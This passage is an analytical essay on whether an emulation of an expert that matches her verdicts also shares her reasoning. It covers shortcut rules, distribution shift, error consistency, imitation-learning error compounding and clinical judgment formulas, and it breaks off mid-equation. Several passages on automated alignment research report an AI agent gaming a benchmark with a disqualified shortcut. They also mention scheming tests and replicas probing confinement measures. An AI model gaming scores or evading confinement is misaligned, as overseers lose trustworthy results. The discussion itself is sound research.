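# Agreeing with an expert's conclusions without sharing the expert's reasoning

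## What it means to match an expert's verdicts and an expert's reasons

Engineers can build a computer system to answer questions as a particular expert would, today usually by giving a language model the expert's papers or past answers and asking it to reply as that person. The natural way to judge such a copy is to count how often its answers match the expert's. But a high count doesn't show whether the copy reaches its answers for the same reasons as the expert. For many purposes this doesn't matter, but it starts to matter when the copy faces a kind of question the expert never answered.

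For example, a researcher who reviews study proposals for a funding body might reject any proposal that lacks a control condition, a comparison group that doesn't receive the treatment under study. Her employer also has an *emulation* of her, a system built to answer as she would, which has learned from her past decisions to reject any proposal whose team has no statistician. In those decisions, lacking a control condition and lacking a statistician nearly always went together, because statisticians tend to insist on controls. The emulation therefore reproduces almost all of her decisions, even though its rule doesn't refer to control conditions.

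*Verdict agreement* is the share of questions on which the system and the expert reach the same final answer. *Reason agreement* is the degree to which they rely on the same considerations, evidence and steps. In this example, there is very high verdict agreement and almost no reason agreement. Measuring verdict agreement only requires comparing two lists of answers, but reason agreement is harder to express as a number because it has layers that can vary separately.

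The most obvious layer is which considerations count at all, such as controls or statisticians. But a better emulation might respond to controls, as the researcher does, and still use different evidence for them. She reads the methods section to find out whether a study has a control, while the emulation relies on the word "randomised" in the abstract. Even if both use the methods section and also consider sample size, they can weigh these considerations differently. For the emulation, a huge sample can make up for a missing control, but for the researcher it never can. The order of the steps can also differ. She might check for a control first and stop reading if there isn't one, while the emulation scores every feature and adds up the scores.

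Psychologists who study choice already measure weights and steps separately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose from pairs of homes or films, then fitted several models to each person's choices. Only about 40% of participants chose as if they were adding up weighted scores for all the attributes. The other participants' choices better fit a simpler procedure, such as going by a single attribute.

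How deep does the match have to go? Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, a proposal from an AI safety company, makes reason agreement the stated aim: it calls for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." The hope is that such systems would have human-like limits and fail in human-like ways. Conjecture does not care whether neural networks or ordinary code run underneath, so long as the system follows the thought process at the level where one can describe it. That seems the right level for comparing reasons too. (Conjecture had human thinking in general in mind, where an emulation in the sense used here copies one person.)

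### Operative, stated and justifying reasons

The word "reason" covers several different things, and mixing them up quickly leads to bad comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it. But a corrupt Chancellor introduces it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, not to reduce obesity.

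*Operative reasons* are the considerations that produced a verdict, such as the husband's company. *Justifying reasons* are considerations that favour the verdict, whether or not anyone acted on them. *Stated reasons* are the ones a person or system gives, such as obesity, which the Chancellor will probably cite in the speech to parliament.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing an operative reason is. Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened, so he can't have been moved by a fact about her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the supposed infidelity, which motivates him, from his belief in it, which explains the killing. This dispute mostly doesn't matter for an emulation, because a language model's verdict depends on particular features of a proposal whether or not the model has motives. One can test whether the verdict depends on the team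 having a statistician, for example, by removing the statistician, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the verdict changes.

Reason agreement compares the expert's operative reasons with the copy's, but it doesn't settle whose are better. The lack of a statistician is a fairly good justifying reason to doubt a study, while the researcher may have operative reasons she would not be proud of. She may, for example, be harder on proposals from a rival laboratory, and a copy that shared all her reasons would be too.

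The comparison is hard to make in practice because one can give an emulation edited proposals indefinitely, but the researcher would get tired and start to recognise them. Asking her for her reasons is easier, but her answer may be inaccurate or incomplete. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher-order thinking. Some subjects did not know that a stimulus had affected their response, and some did not know the stimulus was there. According to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, medical experts who describe a procedure to novices typically omit about 70% of the critical decisions it requires, apparently because much of their knowledge from experience is unconscious.

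People's stated reasons can still be partly accurate. Studies that compare the weights people report with the weights their choices reveal typically find correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools. Morris and colleagues had each participant make 100 choices between options with nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had counted. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of rental homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate at naming the weights, so at least some of the participants' accuracy seems to come from introspection. Participants were less accurate at reporting how they had used the weights to choose.

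It is unclear how much of this applies to a researcher judging a proposal. The participants saw nine labelled attributes and answered questions about them right after choosing, whereas a reviewer gets no list of the things she might be responding to. The experimenters also set the attributes on every trial, which made it possible to work out the weights from the choices. Nobody set the attributes of past proposals, and those with controls also tend to have statisticians, so it is harder to work out from a reviewer's verdicts how much weight she gives to each.

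An expert's published work is also an imperfect record of the expert's reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) test language models on the papers of 217 researchers. They acknowledge that human thinking is implicit and only its products can be observed, so they treat the introductions of papers as an approximation to it, shaped by revision and by the conventions of a field. They score whether a model's reasoning keeps the researcher's premises, strategic preferences, logical patterns and vocabulary, and whether it avoids approaches the researcher has criticised. This is a serious attempt to measure agreement in reasons, but it still compares the model's reasoning with what the researcher chose to write down, and a model could match the vocabulary without sharing any of the reasons.

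### Familiar questions, new questions and shortcuts

*Familiar questions* come from the same range as the questions used to build or test the emulation. *New questions* are outside that range and include ones the expert never worked on. The statistician rule is an example of a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on familiar questions by using a feature that accompanies the right one. A shortcut fails when one feature appears without the other.

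*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes a simple case from image recognition. A set of labelled photographs shows huskies only on snow, and a second, unlabelled set has some huskies on grass. One possible rule is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is that a picture with a lot of white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. Both fit the labelled photographs equally well, and a neural network probably has no built-in bias towards the first, which people find more plausible. The proposal is to search for written instructions that fit the labelled pictures and that people also find plausible. People, or models trained to imitate them, then apply those instructions to the new pictures. The aim, in effect, is to get agreement on the rule before anyone relies on the verdicts.

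A husky on grass is a *diagnostic case*, meaning a question on which two lines of reasoning that usually agree lead to different verdicts. The proposal example has two kinds of diagnostic case. The researcher accepts a careful trial with a control group from a doctor working alone, but the emulation rejects it. She rejects a study without a control group from a large team with two statisticians, but the emulation accepts it.

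New questions and diagnostic cases are different, though easy to confuse. If the researcher starts reviewing for another field, and statisticians there also insist on controls, the emulation will keep agreeing with her about proposals unlike any in its record. Diagnostic cases can also turn up among familiar questions, though rarely. New questions are a problem because someone who has only the old verdicts can't tell which features will still occur together.

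### Why anyone would copy a researcher

Some uses of an emulation are modest and largely avoid questions the expert hasn't already addressed. *DeepConnect* (2026), a tool for people seeking collaborators in other disciplines, gives a language model a researcher's name, fields and abstracts so that a user can rehearse a conversation before making contact. It instructs the model to stick to the publication record and to flag topics outside the researcher's documented expertise.

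The more ambitious proposals come from alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the field as having far more promising directions than people to pursue them. One obvious response is to copy the people. *Project “MIRI as a Service”*, a post from early 2023 or before, is named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing non-profit in the field. The post suggests that the ideal would be to upload the minds of the institute's researchers, with their consent, and run thousands of copies at high speed. As a more modest substitute, it recommends training the best available language model on everything a researcher has written, and repeating the process whenever a better model comes out. Users could then ask the replica to find ways around a set of confinement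 measures, or to explain how their own solution to alignment might go terribly wrong.

Such a copy could be useful without being cleverer than the original. *Preparing for AI-Assisted Alignment Research* predicts that systems that imitate humans will level off at or below human performance, but that their speed and number will let them do research orders of magnitude faster. It also predicts that they will be less prone to strange and exploitative behaviour than systems trained to maximise a reward.

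A commenter on *Project "MIRI as a Service"* proposed giving the same questions to a researcher and the model emulating them, comparing how far their answers differ, and having the researcher rate the model as a substitute on several dimensions. This is a sensible test and far better than none. Comparing the answers measures agreement in verdicts. If the researcher reads the model's explanations closely, the ratings could also pick up some disagreement in reasons, but only in the reasons the model states.

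### When a score decides

Research can also be automated without trying to copy anyone. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a single problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant that it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the nine copies reached 0.97 after five further days. The score did not depend on whether the copies had thought about the problem as the two humans did.

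Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, came closer to testing whether a human's thinking helps. They collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for reducing faults such as deception and sycophancy in AI models. On all seven faults for which the humans offered ideas, the automated researchers' best method beat the best human idea. That comparison favors the automated researchers, since the humans could not revise their ideas and the automated figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The more telling result is that 30 automated runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well on the benchmark as 30 that chose their own direction.

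Reasons still matter in this kind of work. One of Anthropic's automated researchers noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to always pick the most common answer. This is a shortcut in the sense above, and Anthropic disqualified it. Legitimate methods did not always transfer well either. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks outside its development set but only 0.47 on coding tasks, and it brought no statistically significant gain on a production model. But the experimenters could find this out by scoring the method on the new tasks.

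Anthropic itself says that most alignment problems are not this neat. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. Nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers measure stand-ins, such as performance on honesty tests, and judge how much they can infer from the results. That judgement has no clear standard of success, and human reviewers make systematic errors in it. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI researchers to make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that lets the model know it is being tested.

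Copying a trusted person looks most attractive when the copy goes wrong for the same reasons as the person, because a reviewer who knows how that person tends to go wrong could then watch for the same errors in the copy. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers training an AI on the output of a top researcher called Bob until people can trust it to act like Bob even where they cannot check its work. If that succeeded, it would be a fast route to automated research at the level of the best humans. He calls it a very open question whether this can succeed without access to Bob's thoughts, though one that looks amenable to experiment. Experts also disagree about which alignment research is good, so someone has to decide whether Bob is the right person to copy.

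*Alignment as uploading with more steps* attributes the doubt to how a learned emulation is made. The emulation starts from predictions of what Bob does, and it can predict him well without working the way he does, so it may become inaccurate on unfamiliar tasks. A faithful simulation of his brain would carry over to new tasks because it would process them as his brain does. The post suggests giving the learner recordings from the person's brain, which should make prediction so much easier that simulating the person becomes the natural way to do it.

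The ambitious proposals all involve using copies on problems that the original never worked on, so there are no verdicts from the original to compare with the copy's. It would be worth asking Bob for a few, but if he had time to work through every problem, nobody would need a copy, and his first impression of a problem is a poor substitute for what he would conclude after a year on it. Anyone relying on the copy therefore has to infer how well it will do on these problems from how well it matched him on others. The question is when that inference holds, and how much it depends on the copy having matched his reasons as well as his verdicts.

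## Why agreement on past cases leaves the reasoning open

An emulation can match its expert on every question both have been asked for either of two reasons. They may follow procedures that always give the same answer, even though the steps differ. Or they may follow rules that give different answers to some questions, none of which has come up yet. The past verdicts are the same in both cases, but only in the second can the emulation later disagree with the expert.

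Quicksort and mergesort are two standard programs that sort a list by different steps but always reach the same answer. Quicksort picks one item, divides the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and repeats this within each group. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses these programs to distinguish a strategy from a decision rule, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs. The programs have different strategies but the same decision rule. If the list contains only plain numbers, nobody could tell from the sorted list which program produced it.

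The same thing can happen with proposals. Suppose the researcher rejects any proposal without a control condition, and accepts the others if they have at least three of five further merits, such as a large sample. An emulation gives six points for a control and one point for each further merit, and accepts any proposal with nine points or more. A proposal without a control can get at most five points, so the emulation always rejects it. A proposal with a control needs three more points, which is exactly what the researcher asks for. The two agree on every possible proposal, although she stops reading when there is no control and the emulation always adds up all six features. (The psychologist Paul Hoffman made a similar point in 1960 about formulas that describe clinicians' judgements.)

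No diagnostic case exists for this pair, so someone who only wants verdicts on these six features can use the emulation and get the same verdicts. But the agreement depends on the range of inputs. If the funding body adds five more merits to its form, at a point each, a proposal without a control can reach ten points, and the emulation will accept it even though the researcher still won't.

### The proposal example in numbers

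The statistician rule is riskier because diagnostic cases already exist. Suppose, for simplicity, that the researcher accepts exactly those proposals that have a control, and the emulation accepts exactly those whose team has a statistician. The table gives possible numbers for 200 past proposals and 200 proposals in a new field. In the new field, half of the proposals have each feature, and the two features are independent.

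| The proposal has | Researcher | Emulation | Past proposals | New field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a control and a statistician | accepts | accepts | 110 | 50 |
| neither | rejects | rejects | 80 | 50 |
| only a control | accepts | rejects | 5 | 50 |
| only a statistician | rejects | accepts | 5 | 50 |

The two features coincide in 190 of the 200 past proposals, so verdict agreement is 95%. In the new field it is 50%, no better than chance. Agreement fell because the mix of proposals changed, while the researcher and the emulation each kept the same rule.

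How far agreement can fall depends on how much more common the diagnostic cases become. Each of the two kinds made up 2.5% of past proposals and makes up 25% of the new ones, so each is ten times as frequent. If no kind of diagnostic case becomes more than *w* times as frequent, the new rate of disagreement is at most *w* times the old one. Here that limit is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the emulation reaches it because the two kinds together make up half of the new proposals.

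Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, prove a bound of this form for any learned rule and the rule it is meant to approximate. They take the largest ratio over all cases, but the ratio only matters where the two rules disagree, so a rare kind of proposal that both would accept could become a hundred times as common without harm. The bound assumes that the expert still judges the same way, which may not be true if she has learned something in the meantime. It can also be too loose to be useful. If nine of the ten past disagreements had been of one kind and one of the other, the rarer kind would have become fifty times as frequent, and the bound would be 250%.

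There is no bound for cases that never occurred in the past, because the ratio's denominator is zero. Suppose the researcher's funding body didn't take proposals for computer simulations, so none of her past proposals could have been for one. Two emulations could agree with her on every proposal the body did take, while one accepts every simulation and the other rejects them all. Their disagreement with her on simulations could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and more of the old proposals would not narrow that range. Pagnoni and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming that every new case lies within the range of past cases.

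Even within that range, someone has to look at the new cases. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), no amount of labelled data from the old range can make up for having no sample from the new one, even if no case becomes more than twice as common. This sample doesn't need the expert's verdicts. Someone could count how many of the new field's proposals have only one of the two features without asking the researcher to judge any of them, but they would only know to do this if they already suspected the statistician rule.

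Pagnoni and colleagues think people have read too much into a well-known negative result of this type. The result relies on a problem whose cases share no pattern, so a learner knows only the answers to cases it has already seen. Such a problem would be hard even if the range never changed. Where there is a pattern to learn, they argue, a change of range multiplies the error by at most *w*, and a learner can make up for this with more examples. This is encouraging if *w* is modest and known. For example, if diagnostic cases are ten times as common in the new field as in the old one, the emulation needs disagreement below 0.5% in the old field to keep it below 5% in the new one.

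### What 200 matches prove

Suppose the emulation matches the researcher on all 200 past proposals in a test, and that these were chosen at random and kept out of its training. If the two disagree on a fraction *p* of such proposals, the chance of 200 matches in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* is above about 1.5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about 1.5% of proposals of that kind. Lowering this limit to 0.5% would take about 600 matches without a miss.

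A record with no misses doesn't show where the emulation and the researcher would disagree, so nobody can work out how much more common disagreements will become in the new field. Multiplying 1.5% by ten doesn't give a limit of 15%, because the factor of ten came from knowing which proposals the two disagree about. Suppose that only one out of every 200 past proposals has controls without a statistician, or a statistician without controls. An emulation that goes by statisticians would then have a 37% chance of matching the researcher on all 200, but would still agree with her only half the time in the new field.

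A record with a few disagreements can be more useful than a perfect one. In the table, all ten disagreements are about proposals with only one of the two features, and a person who read those ten proposals together could well spot the problem.

### Agreement from accuracy alone, and shared errors

An expert and an emulation can also agree often because both are usually right. Suppose each question has a yes-or-no answer that can be checked without asking the expert, such as whether a study's result held up when other teams repeated it. If the expert and the emulation are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Their chance agreement is therefore 82%, even if all they have in common is being good at the task.

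Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with *error consistency*, which measures whether two answerers get the same questions wrong more often than their accuracy would lead one to expect. They use a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the expert and the emulation agree on 95% of the questions, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

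If a researcher and an emulation of her each get 20 of 200 questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated, they will share about 2 errors and 162 correct answers. If they agree on 95% of the questions, they will share 15 errors and 175 correct answers. Shared errors increase more than sevenfold, while shared correct answers increase by only 8%. Shared errors are also better evidence of shared reasoning, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer, whereas a particular mistake often comes from a particular way of thinking. An emulation that approves the same unreliable studies as the researcher has probably picked up something about how she judges. The evidence is weaker if every other reviewer approved them too, perhaps because the abstracts were misleading, so it is useful to check whether a second expert made the same errors.

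The method can reveal differences that accuracy does not. On ordinary photographs, people and the image-recognition networks of the period were both right about 96% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks with people on line drawings, on silhouettes and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People's errors were consistent with other people's well beyond chance, and the networks' errors were even more consistent with each other's. But error consistency between people and networks was close to zero for the line drawings and the mixed pictures. More recent networks are still not very close to people. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports error consistency between 0.15 and 0.45.

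Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They are not sufficient because two programs can apply the same decision rule through different steps and still make all the same errors. Calling them necessary also seems a little strong, since two reviewers who reason identically and go wrong only when tired will make their errors on different proposals.

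*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that a mismatch in accuracy also limits kappa. If the expert is right 80% of the time and the emulation 95%, they can agree on at most 85% of questions, while chance agreement is 77%, so kappa can't exceed about 0.35. An emulation that reasons exactly as the expert does but avoids her careless slips would get a low score. If both are always right, kappa is undefined because there are no errors to compare. The expert's own verdicts can't be the standard of correctness, because she would then never be wrong and could share no errors with the emulation.

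### Projects made of many judgments

The ambitious uses of an emulation involve long projects, in which each judgment affects the next question. The same is usually true in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from records of an expert acting. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can compound in such settings.

Suppose the program departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. Over *T* steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as *T*²ε, rather than *T*ε, because the first mistake can lead to a situation the expert would never have been in. The record has no examples of what to do there, so the program may get every later step wrong as well. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate this result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret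 Online Learning* and note that on some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the number of steps.

For example, suppose a project has 20 judgments and an emulation agrees with the researcher 95% of the time. If a mistake doesn't affect later judgments, the emulation makes one mistake on average. If every judgment after the first mistake is also wrong, it makes almost eight on average. In both cases, it has a 36% chance of finishing without a mistake. With 99% agreement, the average number of mistakes is 0.2 in the first case and about 2 in the second.

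In research, for example, the emulation might approve a pilot study with no control early in a project because the team includes a statistician. The patients get better, as they would have without the treatment. The next questions are which dose works best and which patients benefit most. Nothing in the researcher's record helps answer them, because she would not have believed the treatment had an effect.

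This is a worst case, and according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), it depends on the program being unable to get back on track. Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, which repeats three steps several times. The program acts, the expert says what she would have done in the situations it reached, and the program trains on her answers along with the old record. If the program then makes few mistakes in the situations it creates, and the expert could recover from those mistakes within a few steps, the total harm from them grows only in proportion to the length of the project. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* adds that in the worst case, even asking the expert brings no improvement over plain copying.

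The problem can be even worse when steering a robot. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous quantities, such as how far to turn a wheel, the error on some innocent-looking tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps. Most research decisions don't involve continuous quantities. Still, DAgger requires the researcher to judge the emulation's half-finished projects, including strange ones she would never have started, which takes up time the emulation was supposed to save. Shared reasons would help. An emulation that valued controls for the same reasons as the researcher might still approve a bad pilot study by mistake, but it would ask for a control in the follow-up, and the project could recover.

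### Whether a preference for simple rules is enough

This may seem too pessimistic, because learners don't choose at random among the rules that fit the past cases. A learner that prefers simple rules may well find the expert's rule if that rule is simple.

Simplicity can favour the researcher's own rule. In the table, going by controls fits all 200 past verdicts, while going by statisticians fits only 190. A learner that can recognise controls would need the statistician rule plus a list of ten exceptions to do equally well, which is more complicated than the researcher's rule. But when the record contains no diagnostic cases, both rules fit perfectly and simplicity is the only basis for choosing between them. It could easily favour the shortcut, because spotting a statistician only takes finding a job title in a list of names, whereas a reader may have to work out from several paragraphs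 of methods whether a study has a control.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, argue that accuracy on familiar cases can't show, without further assumptions, which model will do best on new ones. They trained models that gave the same answers to most questions about pictures while relying on different parts of the picture. Which assumption is right depends on the task. A model should use shape to recognise a husky on grass, but for traffic signs it can be sensible to put colour ahead of shape. A general preference for simplicity isn't enough to determine which feature a task calls for.

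Nelson Goodman gave the problem its philosophical form in the mid-twentieth century with a word he made up, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and people first examine it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the emeralds people will dig up after that date. Grue seems more complicated than green only because English speakers start with green and blue. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define green.

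So whether a rule is simple depends on the terms the learner starts with. A language model trained on human writing starts with mostly human terms, which is a decent reason to expect it not to learn anything as odd as grue. This is a much weaker reason to expect it not to learn the statistician rule, which is also stated in ordinary human terms.

### When good performance requires a causal model

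Richens and Everitt (2024) give a more formal reply in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They prove that any agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which things affect which others, and how strongly, so an agent can use it to predict the effects of an intervention. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To keep judging the patients' risks well without retraining, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms she sees.

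The proof uses only the agent's decisions. Someone changes the environment in known ways, mixes these changes in different proportions, and looks for the proportions at which the agent's best decision switches from one option to another. The two options are equally good at each switch, which gives information about the underlying probabilities. With enough switches, one can reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the outcome. The reconstruction is exact for a perfect agent, and for one that falls slightly short of the best possible result, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall.

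Suppose the task is to predict which studies will give reliable results, and someone adds a statistician to every team without changing anything else. A rule that accepts any proposal with a statistician on the team would now accept them all and do badly. A system that still predicts well must be responding to something closer to what makes studies reliable, so its success would rule out that shortcut.

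But the theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must do well under all mixtures of *local* changes to the environment, meaning changes that set or shift one thing without regard to the others, including changes to things it can't observe. This task is made easier by the assumption that the agent knows what has changed. The best decision must also depend on the environment, and the agent's decision must not affect the environment in ways that matter for the outcome. Even then, the theorem has exceptions, but only in finely balanced environments. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment, as a researcher's do.

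To apply the theorem to an emulation, a tester would have to change controls, statisticians, sample sizes and everything else that matters, separately and together, and check that the emulation does well each time. With ten yes-or-no features, the tester can leave each one alone, fix it at yes, fix it at no or reverse it, which gives more than a million combinations even before mixing them. Two hundred past proposals are far too few to cover these. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that does well under a smaller set of changes has some causal knowledge, but less of it.

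They also give an example that counts against relying on the old record. Without further assumptions, even a learner with unlimited data on how features and labels go together can't tell, in general, whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause the features. It needs to know this to do well when both change.

The theorem concerns what makes a decision good, not what the expert believes. If the researcher and the emulation both pass the full test, they must have nearly the same causal model, and so they substantially agree in their reasons. If she is wrong about what makes studies reliable, an emulation that passes will disagree with her and be right. One could instead score the emulation on whether it matches her verdicts, so that the causal model is a model of how she reaches them. That would come close to capturing the reasons behind her verdicts. But the test would then have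 to change whatever happens in her head between reading and deciding, such as her dislike of a rival laboratory, and no tester can switch that on and off.

Even if an agent passed every test, we would not know what steps it took to reach its decisions. The theorem implies that one can recover a causal model from the agent's decisions, but not that the agent works through that model in any particular order. Two systems could have the same model and use it differently, just as quicksort and mergesort produce the same sorted list through different steps.

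Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps, and shows that an agent concerned only with the next step can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average, and lets it choose partly at random. His method turns predictions into bets. If one side of a bet wins 75% of the time and the agent's chance of success is within 2% of the best possible, it can choose the wrong side at most 3% of the time, so it must be able to tell which side is better. When the odds are nearly even, choosing the wrong side barely lowers the chance of success, so good performance is little evidence that the agent can tell which side is better.

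Diagnostic cases are still necessary when the assumptions are relaxed in this way. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will distinguish between states that its tasks never test. If none of the tasks separates controls from statisticians, an agent can get a perfect score without distinguishing between them.

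## Formulas and rule systems built from individual experts

Psychologists were using arithmetic formulas to copy individual experts decades before language models existed. They gave clinicians a set of cases, recorded their judgments, and looked for a formula that would reproduce those judgments. Many of the cases had known answers, so some of these studies could also compare the formula's accuracy with the expert's, and on average the formula was more accurate.

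For the method to work, every case has to consist of the same list of cues, which are pieces of information in the form of numbers, such as test scores. The formula predicts the expert's rating as a weighted sum of the cues:

J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

Here J is the rating, each X is a cue and each A is the weight on that cue. Multiple regression, a standard procedure, finds the weights whose predictions correlate most highly with the expert's ratings, without using the correct answers. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions and ratings rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no tendency to do so.

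*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) reports how closely such formulas can match a person's ratings. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues. The best weighted sum of the cues correlated .948 with Judge 15's ratings and .829 with Judge 18's. On a separate sample of profiles, the correlations were .937 and .837. Both judges rated the same people again several days later. Judge 15's two sets of ratings correlated only .876, so the formula matched this judge's ratings more closely than the judge's own second attempt did. For Judge 18, the formula and the second attempt matched about equally well. After allowing for inconsistency, however, a weighted sum still left about 18% of the variation in Judge 18's ratings unexplained.

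Experts often object that they don't just add things up. A psychologist whom Hoffman calls D rated how sociable people were from eight personality scales. He said he looked for overall patterns, paid little attention to scores near the average, and treated some scales in pairs. The scales for change and affiliation, for example, were supposed to affect his rating only if both were quite high or both quite low. Hoffman turned this description into a formula that multiplied the paired scales and emphasised extreme scores. The formula correlated .88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated .91. With a sample of one, Hoffman concludes only that the complicated formula brought no demonstrable gain. He also found that D had overrated the importance of the paired scales, and suggests that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

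It doesn't follow that D was adding. Hoffman supposes that X + Y predicts a judge's ratings from two cues very well. Then √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the expression under the root is (X + Y)². The two formulas give the same result whenever X + Y isn't negative, as quicksort and mergesort do, so we can't tell from the ratings which of them the judge used, if either. D's two formulas give different results for some people, so well-chosen profiles could have distinguished them.

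Hoffman warns that even a formula that predicted an expert's judgments perfectly might not describe the expert's mental process. He calls such a formula *paramorphic*, a word he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures, so a test of composition alone cannot distinguish them. Similarly, a paramorphic formula accounts for the judgments but leaves open how the expert reached them.

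The weights can also mislead when cues are correlated. Hoffman considers a judge who uses a pupil's school record and ignores the father's IQ, which correlates with it. If the formula includes both, the father's IQ correctly gets a weight of zero. But suppose someone fits a formula to the researcher's verdicts on proposals, and records whether each team had a statistician but not whether the study had a control. The presence of a statistician will then get a large weight, and no one could tell from the formula that the researcher never checked for a statistician.

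### Experts' reports of their own weights

Hoffman also had the judges divide 100 points among the cues to show how much each had counted. Judge 18's points agreed well with the fitted weights, but Judge 15's differed greatly from them on three of the nine cues, even though Judge 15 was the one whose ratings a weighted sum reproduced almost perfectly. Evidently a formula can predict an expert's ratings very well even when its weights don't match the expert's own account of how much each cue counted.

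Later studies put the same question to clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed them in 1971 and concluded that self-insight was poor, because every study that allowed the comparison had found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson, who were generally sceptical about introspection, thought it more striking that nearly all the studies had found at least some correspondence. They attributed this to training. Clinicians learn from their teachers that a high score on the schizophrenia scale indicates severe illness, so they could have given roughly the right weights before seeing any patients.

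Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed, as controls, asking for the weights in advance or asking what weights the average clinician uses, and then checking whether the expert's report about himself predicts his judgments any better. They suspected that a stockbroker's account of his neighbour's weights might predict the stockbroker's own judgments just as well.

Morris and colleagues used a similar control when they compared people's reports with those of observers, and their result counts against that suspicion. Nisbett and Wilson's position also met resistance much earlier. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats their dispute with Ericsson and Simon, who defended some kinds of verbal report, as typical of how polarised opinion on introspection had become. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, a review ten years after the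 original paper questioned its idea of a mental "process" and argued that it is hard to test introspection unambiguously. Wilson admitted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

An expert's own list of cues is still useful to someone building an emulation of her judgment, but it needs checking against her actual verdicts. The list is least informative when it matches the textbook, because she would probably have given that list whether or not she followed it.

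### When the copy is more accurate than the clinician

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared clinicians with formulas fitted to their own judgments. The cases were 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, each with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic the patient seemed. Clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores distinguished the two diagnoses, which should have made the task hard for a weighted sum.

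Validity, the measure of accuracy, is the correlation with the actual diagnosis. It was .28 for the typical clinician and .31 for the typical formula, which Goldberg had fitted to a clinician's ratings without using the diagnoses.

An equation known as the *lens model* shows where the difference comes from. It splits a judge's validity, r, into two parts:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

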